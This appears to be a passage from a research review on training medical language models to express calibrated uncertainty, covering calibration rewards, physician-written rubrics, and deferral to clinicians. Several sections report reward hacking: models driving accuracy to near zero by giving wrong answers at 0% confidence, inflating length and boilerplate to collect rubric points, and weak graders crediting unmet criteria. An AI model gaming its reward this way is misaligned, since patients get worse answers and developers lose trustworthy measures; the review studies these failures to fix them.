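A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average by giving its best answer at 70% confidence, and nothing by answering "unknown" at 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every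 set of questions. The same happened with the logarithmic reward. *Rewarding Doubt* avoided the problem because its training couldn't change the answers.

Adding a point for a right answer prevents this only if the penalty isn't too large. If the Brier penalty is doubled, honest confidence earns on average

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. A model with a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.08 by doing its best and 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. With the full logarithmic penalty, deliberate errors earn more whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. The table shows what happened to accuracy when Tan and colleagues trained the model on questions like those used by Damani and colleagues.

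| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point for a right answer only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Point minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Point minus doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Point minus logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |

As the formulas predict, the faulty rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to about zero, but on an easier set the doubled Brier penalty did almost no harm. A developer who tested such a reward only on easy cases might miss the problem. In medicine, such a reward could lead a model to stop trying to diagnose patients whose condition is uncertain.

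A simple test shows whether a model can game a reward by making deliberate errors. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Suppose the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, $p$. As $p$ rises, the honest model's average reward then changes at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. In a sensible reward, $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so this difference is smallest at $p = 0$. If $f(0) \ge g(0)$, a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward, and the model gains nothing from deliberate errors.

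At 0% confidence, the Brier-based reward is 0 for both right and wrong answers. Doubling the Brier penalty makes a wrong answer earn more than a right one at that confidence, 0 compared with −1. A logarithmic penalty can avoid this problem if developers shrink it and cap the confidence. Tan and colleagues maintained accuracy when they divided the logarithmic penalty by about 5.

They also prove that every reward that meets these conditions can be built from the penalty $t/(1-t)$ that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams with a confidence threshold $t$. A model that states 70% is in effect answering every exam with a threshold below 70% and abstaining on the rest. Its average score over all thresholds, weighted by $2(1-t)$, is 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one, the same as under the Brier-based reward.

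That weighting favours low thresholds. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. This penalises confident errors much more heavily, and a model still maximises its expected reward by stating its true confidence. It might suit questions about drug doses. In the experiments it made models less overconfident, but a reward with the right optimum can still make training harder. On the difficult mathematics problems, the small Qwen model trained with this reward got only 33% of the easiest group right, compared with 53% when the reward counted only right answers.

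### Calibration training on medical images

In *Just how sure are you?*, published in June 2026, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each question had four versions, which paired either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or new ones. The models answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for stated confidence. If accuracy fell from 80% to 30% without the image, for example, training pushed stated confidence down by 50 points.

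Only the first test set in the table comes from the same collection as the training questions.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 71% → 81% | 15 → 18 points | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 46% → 46% | 45 → 10 points | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 24% → 23% | 66 → 18 points | 0.49 → 0.51 |
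| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 59% → 66% | 38 → 14 points | 0.57 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 49% → 49% | 50 → 6 points | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 20% → 19% | 79 → 31 points | 0.50 → 0.49 |

The training reduced calibration error by an average of 60% or more across the three test sets. MedGemma's error rose on questions from its own training collection, though its confidence became far better at picking out wrong answers. The error may have risen partly because an extra term in the training pulls confidence towards 50%. With the weights used for MedGemma, that term and the Brier term alone would lead a model that is right 90% of the time to state 58% confidence. The comparison between versions of each question partly offsets this pull.

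On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the large drop in calibration error is of limited use because AUROC stayed at chance. The models had learned to state lower confidence but not to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Their Brier scores were 0.26 and 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by stating 50% every time. A clinician would still get a warning that such answers are generally unreliable.

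Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used reinforcement learning on a similar task and published their results in August 2026. Their measure of confidence is the average token probability of the answer, so the model doesn't state a number at all. On top of the usual point for a right answer, the reward adds the confidence $C$ if the answer is right and subtracts half of it if the answer is wrong. The average of this extra part is

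$$C\left[p - 0.5(1-p)\right]$$

This reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Whenever the model's chance of being right, $p$, is above one third, it maximizes its expected reward by stating the highest possible confidence, $C$. At a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.55 for stating full confidence and only 0.39 for stating 70%.

The results fit this analysis. The last column shows the calibration error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it were always certain.

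| Test set | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 76.7% | 20.2 points | 23.3 points |
| SLAKE | 87.3% | 11.5 points | 12.7 points |
| PathVQA | 68.9% | 29.0 points | 31.1 points |

Du and colleagues report that CARE had the lowest calibration error of the models they compared, and that confidence rose during training. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from higher accuracy, though they interpret the results as confidence aligning better with accuracy. On multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, for example, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 66% to 86% and cut calibration error from 34 points to 10. At 86% accuracy, a model that always stated complete certainty would have a calibration error of 14 points.

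The accuracy figures in the table also seem to combine two differently trained models. The version that went through both stages of training scored 62% on open questions and 66% on closed ones in VQA-RAD, so it can't have averaged 76.7%. Taking the better version's score for each question type gives about that figure.

### What a calibrated number leaves out

All these methods require knowing which answers are right, and many patient questions have no answer key. The trivia experiment counted an answer as right if enough of its words matched the key, a rule that would reject "a clot in the lung" if the key were "pulmonary embolism". Such errors also affect the confidence a model learns to state. If the marking wrongly rejected one in ten right answers, a model that was always right would get the highest reward by stating 90% confidence.

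Most of the methods also produce one number for the whole answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains models to state their confidence in each claim of a long answer. It corrects the confidence attached to each claim in a model's answer according to whether the claim is true, then uses preference training to favour the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so the model learns only about confidence. Preference training may also teach models to drop hedges when it relies on raters' tastes, but here the preferences come from fact-checking.

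Even with a well-calibrated number for each claim, the man with anaemia doesn't know what to do about it. If a model lacks a fact, such as whether he takes aspirin, these rewards teach it to state a lower number rather than ask him. Damani's model wrote out its doubts, but the reward scored only the number that followed, so nothing ensured that the written reasons were true or useful. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near 0%. The first would usually serve a patient better, provided the model also named the missing information.

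The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Companies may use similar rewards to train commercial chatbots, but these experiments can't show how well the rewards would work there.

### Whether later preference training would undo it

No study seems to have tested whether a model trained to state calibrated confidence stays calibrated after preference training on raters' choices.

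There is reason to expect some damage to calibration, because the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured high confidence scores over low ones, and training can greatly amplify even a modest preference. If raters never saw the confidence scores, their choices would not directly influence them, although training could still change how the model assigns them.

Studies of other skills suggest that later training on other preferences may partly undo a model's calibration. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models on one preference and then another, and measured how strongly they still favoured the answers from the first round. The preference for harmless answers weakened by 24% after training on helpfulness, while the preference for helpful answers weakened by 69% after training on harmlessness. If calibration behaved the same way, the damage would depend heavily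 on how much the later preferences conflicted with it.

Fine-tuning on example answers can make a model's stated confidence less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that this generally happened on a test of common misconceptions. In one case, standard fine-tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, and a method designed to reduce such losses still worsened it by 9.1. *SEAT* (2025) reports that models that previously said they didn't know something confidently made up answers after conventional fine-tuning on unrelated new facts. A hospital that updated a calibrated model with its own guidelines might have the same problem.

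In a more reassuring result, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO changed models' general abilities and habits much less than fine-tuning on example answers did. The study covered seven models trained on legal and medical data, and in a matched comparison the average loss was about 3% with DPO and 13% with fine-tuning. These averages cover many behaviours, though, so stated confidence could change while most of the others stayed the same.

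In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong answers, which should harm calibration more than ordinary preference training does. Calibration error rose by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. But the training was brief, and the model hadn't learned to state calibrated confidence beforehand, so its calibration had less room to worsen.

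Researchers could test this directly with fairly modest resources by taking a model trained with the Brier-based reward, running ordinary DPO on it, and measuring its calibration error and AUROC on medical questions before and after. They could also compare raters who see the confidence numbers with raters who don't. Developers could train calibration last, or keep the calibration reward running during preference training, but they would then have to check that the model still behaved as raters wanted in other ways.

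## Training on physician-written rubrics

Rubrics offer a way to score free-text answers to questions that have no answer key. For each case, physicians write down what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid, and assign points to each criterion. A second language model, the grader, then checks an answer against the criteria one by one. The usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

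Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, negative if the criterion describes a fault, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Training uses this score instead of a reward model's, so no rater has to choose between two answers.

### Points for a named doubt

A short rubric for the man whose chest hurts after he helped a friend move might look like this. The last two columns score the flat answer that includes a disclaimer and the informative answer, which names the alternatives and mentions climbing stairs.

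| Criterion | Points | Flat with a disclaimer | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a strained muscle as a likely cause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mentions a heart problem or a clot in the lung as possible | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Asks about pain on exertion, or explains what to do if there is any | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists the signs that mean he should call an ambulance | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| States a single diagnosis as certain | −8 | −8 | 0 |
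| Total out of 25 | | −4 | 25 |

The disclaimer scores no points because the rubric has no criterion for it. Two of the three audit methods described earlier would have ranked these answers in the opposite order. Physicians also set the penalty for false certainty before they see any answer, so a fluent reply can't sway them. But they have to agree on the criteria, and the two clinicians in Afrasyab's study disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies they judged.

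Jiang and colleagues propose a finer scale for expressed uncertainty, from 1 to 5. False certainty scores 1, and a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" scores 2. An answer scores 3 if it names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray. To score 5, it must also separate what is established from what is only possible and, where relevant, give a next step that would reduce the doubt. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether clinicians apply the scale consistently, and they note that a good score on one case doesn't establish calibration.

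### OpenAI's physician reviews

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it works with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who had reviewed over 700,000 example answers. The physicians look for answers that miss context, sound too confident or should send someone to care more directly, and their comments become rubrics. OpenAI describes these rubrics as a way to measure answers and doesn't say whether they also serve as rewards in training.

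OpenAI also had physicians answer representative health questions, with unlimited time and access to the internet but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' answers for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping with health decisions. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context.

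OpenAI produced these results by judging its own product against criteria it chose. The completeness criterion also favours a system that can write long answers without effort. More importantly, OpenAI published no calibration figures, so it is unclear whether the model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. OpenAI reports that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. If the tone of the answers stayed the same, this drop would have reduced overconfidence, but OpenAI gives no figures on tone either.

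### Rubrics as a training reward

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with rubrics as the reward. Another language model wrote these rubrics for about 2,000 Chinese medical dialogues, basing them on physician-written criteria from OpenAI's HealthBench. A physician who checked 60 cases considered 90.7% of the generated criteria clinically meaningful.

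The table shows scores on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations that the researchers kept out of training. The first three rows below the total each cover one type of conversation, and the last three each cover one type of criterion.

| Score | Before training | 2,000 dialogues | 28,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| Emergency referrals | 9.3 | 39.9 | 51.6 |
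| Hedging | 12.2 | 32.2 | 43.8 |
| Seeking context | 8.5 | 37.8 | 50.5 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Quality of communication | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

Two published cases show what the model learned. In one, a woman reports severe daily mood swings a month after giving birth. The original model reassured her. The trained model also told her to contact emergency services if she had thoughts of harming herself or others, which earned 10 points and avoided a 10-point penalty for omitting it. In the other, someone asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The original model claimed that the tea works as well as antidepressants and lost 10 points. The trained model declined to make a definitive statement, described the limited evidence and recommended talking to a professional.

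Raters who prefer plain answers might well have chosen the original reply about saffron, so this is some evidence that rubrics can reward expressions of doubt that raters would penalise. But Wang and colleagues picked the cases, and the hedging score counts all the points a model earns in conversations that involve uncertainty, including points for unrelated facts, so it doesn't measure calibration.

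With the larger training set, completeness rose by 48 points and accuracy by only 14. Answers also got longer during training, from about 560 tokens to 2,288 in one run. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in communication quality partly to longer answers and "defensive hedging", which they trace to criteria that penalise false reassurance. They consider this an acceptable trade-off for catching more emergencies. That depends on whether patients still notice the warning in a longer answer, which a score for including the warning doesn't measure.

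### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for this problem by scoring the same answers in two ways. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each case, the kind of score that Wang and colleagues report. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. One of these criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

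The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on machine-written medical rubrics, most with 20 to 30 criteria, and added up the points as in the formula above. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. In one, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

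A rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident helps explain this. It has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. An answer earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, but it also earns 8 for repeating the patient's statement that the pain followed a car accident. Not presenting a single diagnosis as certain earns 9 points, so a model that shows false certainty loses less than 4% of the total and can easily make up the points on other criteria.

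The researchers measured these incentives directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed, on a scale where full marks are 100. The last column shows the result for ProRubric, their proposed alternative.

| Edit to the answer | Points added up | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
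| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Adding a needless test raises the score by only 0.3 points, less than the effect of a paraphrase, so adding up points doesn't directly reward it. Nor does it discourage the test, because no criterion forbids it. Deleting the key advice lowers the score by less than a point, so an answer that drops the advice and names one more item would score about six points higher. Adding relevant material that nobody asked for raises the score far more, by 22.7 points.

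Two language models also compared the answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of medical pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. The measured fall in appropriateness varied by judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians' ratings nearly as well as other physicians did. It was 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a model from the same family as the training grader.

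### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the likely causes. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the car accident case, the group on possible causes is worth 118 of the 233 points, and an answer that gives a definitive diagnosis gets none of them. False certainty can therefore lose half of the reward instead of 4%. Jiang and colleagues use a similar rule to score the questions a model asks the patient. A model that misses an essential question can score at most 2 out of 5, however many other useful questions it asks.

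The table compares ways of training the same model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Points added up, critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
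| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. A shorter answer can still consist mostly of easy points. Giving critical criteria more weight also barely helped. Having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the rule that every criterion must hold isn't essential. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

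ProRubric still left the model well below its untrained version on appropriateness. The model's reply to the fever message met both criteria but was 5,277 characters long, which is a lot for a worried parent to read. One reason is that points still add up across groups. The published figures also imply that unrequested material raises ProRubric's reward by more than 30 points, a larger increase than under the ordinary sum. Adding one criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking raised appropriateness further, to 43.1, without lowering coverage.

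Fine-tuning on example answers did better than any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same model on about 26,000 answers, each chosen from six for its rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Accuracy on a medical exam fell by about 6 points, whereas ProRubric left it unchanged. Rubrics may therefore be safer for choosing answers to imitate than as a reward to maximise. However, the examples may also have been better than anything the small model could write.

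### Stronger graders

A grader can also award points that an answer hasn't earned. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied. With the weak grader on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these decisions early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

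The strong grader applied the rubric fairly well, but the larger problem was that the rubric rewarded the wrong mix of qualities. About 90% of its weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, while factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8.

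Language models had written those rubrics, and physicians might write better ones. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less one-sided, with 76% of the weight for including something and 22% for avoiding something. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B directly on HealthBench, and the reward rose while three stronger judges gave the model's answers lower scores on held-out cases. Physician-written criteria therefore don't prevent this problem if the grader is weak.

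In Fan and Yoon's main example, someone asks how often to have checkups after a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still awarded the points. Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82% of the points it had given before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 70%. A model trained with such graders can learn to mention a missing fact without asking for it.

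### From confidence to coverage

Rubrics seem to weaken the preference for confident answers wherever a criterion rewards expressing doubt, asking a question or making a referral. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model went from meeting 26% of the criteria for safety disclaimers and advice to see a professional to meeting 60%, the largest increase of any category. Training on these rubrics therefore added the kind of statement that preference training can remove. Many of the added statements were probably boilerplate, since a typical criterion requires the model to recommend "a healthcare provider before taking any action".

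In the experiments that added up points, a preference for length and coverage became dominant. This fault differs from overconfidence but can harm patients in a similar way. The man with chest pain may never reach a warning to call an ambulance if it comes after 350 words on posture and ibuprofen. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that OpenAI's newer HealthBench evaluations penalise longer answers, which suggests that OpenAI recognises the risk.

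Some overconfidence can also remain, because a rubric penalises only the faults it lists. Mahmoud and colleagues note that it is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could be overconfident or subtly wrong. If no criterion covers the ibuprofen dose, a model loses no points for stating a wrong dose with complete certainty.

None of these studies measured calibration. The sample rubric gives the same 6 points for mentioning a heart problem whether its probability is 1% or 30%. A proper scoring rule would reward the model for telling the two apart. Developers could use a rubric to grade what an answer must tell the patient and a scoring rule to grade the probabilities it states, at least in cases where doctors later establish the diagnosis.

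## Systems that pass uncertain cases to a clinician

A well-calibrated probability can also determine who answers a question. If a model assigns only 80% probability to its explanation for a man's chest pain, software can send his message to a clinician. Whether this helps depends on how much harm errors cause, how much time clinicians spend on reviews, and whether the 80% is accurate.

### When to defer

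Suppose a wrong answer does 20 units of harm and a clinician's review costs 1 unit. If the chance of an error is $e$, answering costs $20e$ on average and deferring costs 1, so the system should defer whenever

$$20e > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e > 5\%$$

Now suppose the model's stated confidence is 97% on cases where its accuracy is only 80%. The system calculates the expected cost of answering as 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 per case, which is less than the review cost of 1, so it sends none of these cases to a clinician. The actual expected cost of answering is 20 × 0.2 = 4 per case, four times the cost of a review.

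This rule assumes that clinicians make no errors. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the clinician's error rate in the break-even threshold. If the clinician gets a share $c$ of the cases wrong, deferring costs $1 + 20c$, and the system should defer only when $e$ is above 5% + $c$. If the clinician gets 10% of these cases wrong, the threshold is 15%.

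*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the trade-off between errors and rejected cases to a 1970 paper by Chow. Later methods, known as learning to defer, also take the expert's accuracy into account during training. A system trained this way could keep a case that is hard for it if clinicians do even worse.

Researchers describe such systems by their coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, and their selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Suppose the model that is right 80% of the time is wrong on 4% of cases in one half and 36% in the other. If it states 80% confidence on every case, it is calibrated, but the system has to defer them all, for an average loss of 1 per case. If its confidence separates the two halves, the system can answer the easier half and defer the rest. Coverage is then 50%, selective risk is 4%, and the average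 loss is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The loss is only slightly lower, but clinicians review half as many cases.

Real systems have done much worse than this. For example, Wienholt's semantic-entropy filter for GPT-4o let through answers for 47% of cases, and 24% of those answers were wrong.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used it to test medical models. One version works like this:

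1. The model answers a few hundred questions with known answers, and software records the probability it gave to each right answer.
2. The software finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach, with a small correction for the number of questions. Say it is 8%.
3. For a new question, the set contains every answer to which the model gives at least 8%.

Suppose the model gives 70% to a strained muscle, 15% to a heart problem, 10% to a clot in the lung and 5% to pneumonia. The set contains the first three, so a system that defers whenever the set has more than one answer would pass the case to a clinician. If the model gave 97% to a strained muscle, the set would contain only that diagnosis, and the system would answer.

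The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. But if a model is often nearly certain of wrong answers, many right answers get almost no probability, so the cut-off has to fall and the sets grow. This probably happened to GPT-4.1 in one of the tests by Machcha and colleagues, on questions with an average of about 5.7 options. Without step-by-step reasoning, it got 76% right and its sets averaged 2.4 options. With a prompt to reason first, it got 82% right, but its sets averaged 5.1 options, so a hospital using that version would have had to defer almost every case to a clinician.

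The 90% is also an average over all sets, and isn't guaranteed for the answers the system keeps. If half the sets are large and contain the right answer 98% of the time, the other half could each hold a single answer that is right only 82% of the time. The guarantee would still be met, but the selective risk would be 18%.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the ones used to set the cut-off, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of patients and questions. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of adults and 70% of children, and 80% of the patients used to set the cut-off were adults. The average is then the guaranteed 90%. If a children's clinic adopts the system, the rate falls to 70%, and the staff can't detect the drop from the sets themselves. The clinic would have to set a new cut-off with marked cases of its own.

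*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* uses class-conditional conformal prediction, which sets a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. The prediction sets must then include heart attack for 90% of the people who are having one, rather than include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients overall. This is closer to what medicine needs, but it requires enough labelled cases of every dangerous condition, including rare ones.

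### Whether models choose to abstain

A developer can let the model choose when to abstain instead of applying a cut-off. Machcha and colleagues tested this with their benchmark MedAbstain, published in January 2026. The benchmark has 1,007 questions from US licensing exams and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question came in four versions, with or without an "abstain" option, and with or without the fact that mattered most for the answer. GPT-4.1-mini selected and removed that fact.

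The table shows some of the results on AMBOSS questions, for models that answered without worked examples or a prompt to reason step by step. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact missing | Selective risk, key fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37% | 36% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 45% | 55% |
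| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 21% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.4% | 2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The most accurate models never abstained, although they got 40% to 51% of the incomplete questions wrong. Larger models were no better at abstaining. The smallest model abstained often, but no more often when the key fact was missing, so its abstentions were almost no help in telling whether a question could be answered.

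The prompt may have caused part of this failure. It said that one option was correct and asked for the model's "best effort", which discourages abstaining. A developer could write a prompt for clinical use that encourages abstaining instead.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain makes models safer and raises their uncertainty far more than missing facts do. The option is clearly useful, because models can hardly abstain on a multiple-choice test without it. The claim about uncertainty is weaker, because it rests on the size of the conformal sets, and an extra option can enlarge a set without changing the medical options in it. For GPT-4.1-nano with step-by-step reasoning, the average set grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase equal to the one option the researchers had added.

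Annotators also checked 49 incomplete questions answered by Qwen models. They judged that abstaining was right in 38, and the models had abstained in 5 of those. The models also abstained in 2 of the 11 that an expert could have answered. Of the 7 abstentions, 5 (71%) were therefore appropriate, and the paper concludes from this that models rarely abstain unnecessarily. However, a model that abstained at random would have done about as well, because abstaining was appropriate in 78% of all the cases.

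### Handing cases to another model

Two systems from 2026 defer on the basis of a measured signal, but neither passes the case to a clinician.

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, August 2026) tested how language models judged whether 955 lung nodules were malignant. The models read a short text describing each nodule's size, position, shape and edges. Platt scaling corrected their stated confidence, and uncertain nodules went to Certain-Net, a model trained on the scans themselves.

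The system deferred 23.5% of the nodules. Its combined accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for Certain-Net alone. The language model must have been right on at least 83% of the nodules it kept, because even if it had made all of the system's errors, they would amount to 17% of those nodules. Correcting the confidence raised coverage from 65.5% to 76.5% with almost no change in performance, so better calibration led to fewer deferrals in this case.

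Islam and colleagues set the cut-off at the point where deferring more nodules brought little further improvement, so the system did not defer any nodule with an estimated chance of cancer below 22% or above 78%. It would label a nodule with an estimated 20% chance of cancer "benign" without deferring it. That may be reasonable when the second model is wrong on 15% of nodules, since the rule for a fallible reviewer gives a threshold of about 20% with the example costs. A radiologist who made fewer errors would justify a much lower cut-off, as would treating a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

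The test also made the task easier than it would be in a hospital. Radiologists had already rated every feature in the text descriptions, so the system didn't save them from reading the scan. The researchers left out nodules that the typical radiologist had rated as indeterminate, the ones most likely to need deferral. The reference labels were also radiologists' opinions rather than biopsy results. The paper's statistical limit on the system's error rate, 25.6% in the worst of five test groups, applies only to new cases from the same source, as does the conformal guarantee.

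*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that uses semantic entropy to decide which cases to flag. The system interviews a patient until it has covered eight features of the symptom, such as when it began and what makes it worse. It then produces five lists of possible diagnoses and measures how much they differ. If the entropy exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system flags the case for a "safety supervisor", which is another language model.

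The average entropy was 0.93, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag most cases. The formula may explain the high average, because it pools all the diagnoses and measures how evenly they are distributed. If all five lists name the same three diagnoses, each diagnosis makes up a third of the total and the entropy is 1, the maximum. The score therefore can't distinguish samples that agree on several possible diagnoses from samples that disagree.

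On 150 simulated patients, accuracy was 38.0% for a basic version and 49.3% for the full system. But the full system got credit if the right diagnosis appeared in any of its five lists, while the basic version had only one list. With a single list, the more thorough interview lowered accuracy to 32.7%. Srivastava and colleagues left the supervisor out of the evaluation, so the experiment did not test whether the handoff prevents errors.

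### When to commit during a conversation

In many consultations, a model can wait for the patient to say more instead of answering immediately. Srirag and colleagues found that models often chose a level of urgency too early. In *DoC* (November 2026), Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh tried to train a model to wait. The model follows a conversation between patients and emergency staff, and after every second remark it either gives a diagnosis or waits. The paper calls waiting "deferring", but the model does not pass the case to a clinician.

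Recorded conversations include a final diagnosis but don't mark when it became clear. The researchers estimated this moment as the earliest point from which a model kept naming the right diagnosis in at least three quarters of its attempts. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to withhold a diagnosis before that point and give it afterward. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for committing early, being right the first time and staying right.

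The reward subtracts 4.5 points for a wrong first diagnosis and 1.5 for never giving one. It is less cautious than those two figures suggest, because never committing also incurs a penalty for delay. With all terms included, at the last remark of a conversation a right diagnosis scores 0 points, a wrong one −5.5 and silence −3.5. Naming a diagnosis therefore has a higher expected score than silence whenever its chance of being right is above about 36%. That threshold may suit an assistant that offers suggestions to a paramedic, but it would be far too low for a system that acted alone.

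On 60 simulated emergencies, the small trained model gave its first diagnosis after an average of 22% of the conversation and was right 76.7% of the time. On 69 conversations from history-taking exams, it gave its first diagnosis after an average of 38.5% of the conversation and was right 51.2% of the time. Waiting until the end would have raised its accuracy by only about 3 points on the emergencies, but by 8 points on the exams. Claude Opus 5, without special training, scored 82.8% on the emergencies and 53.6% on the exams.

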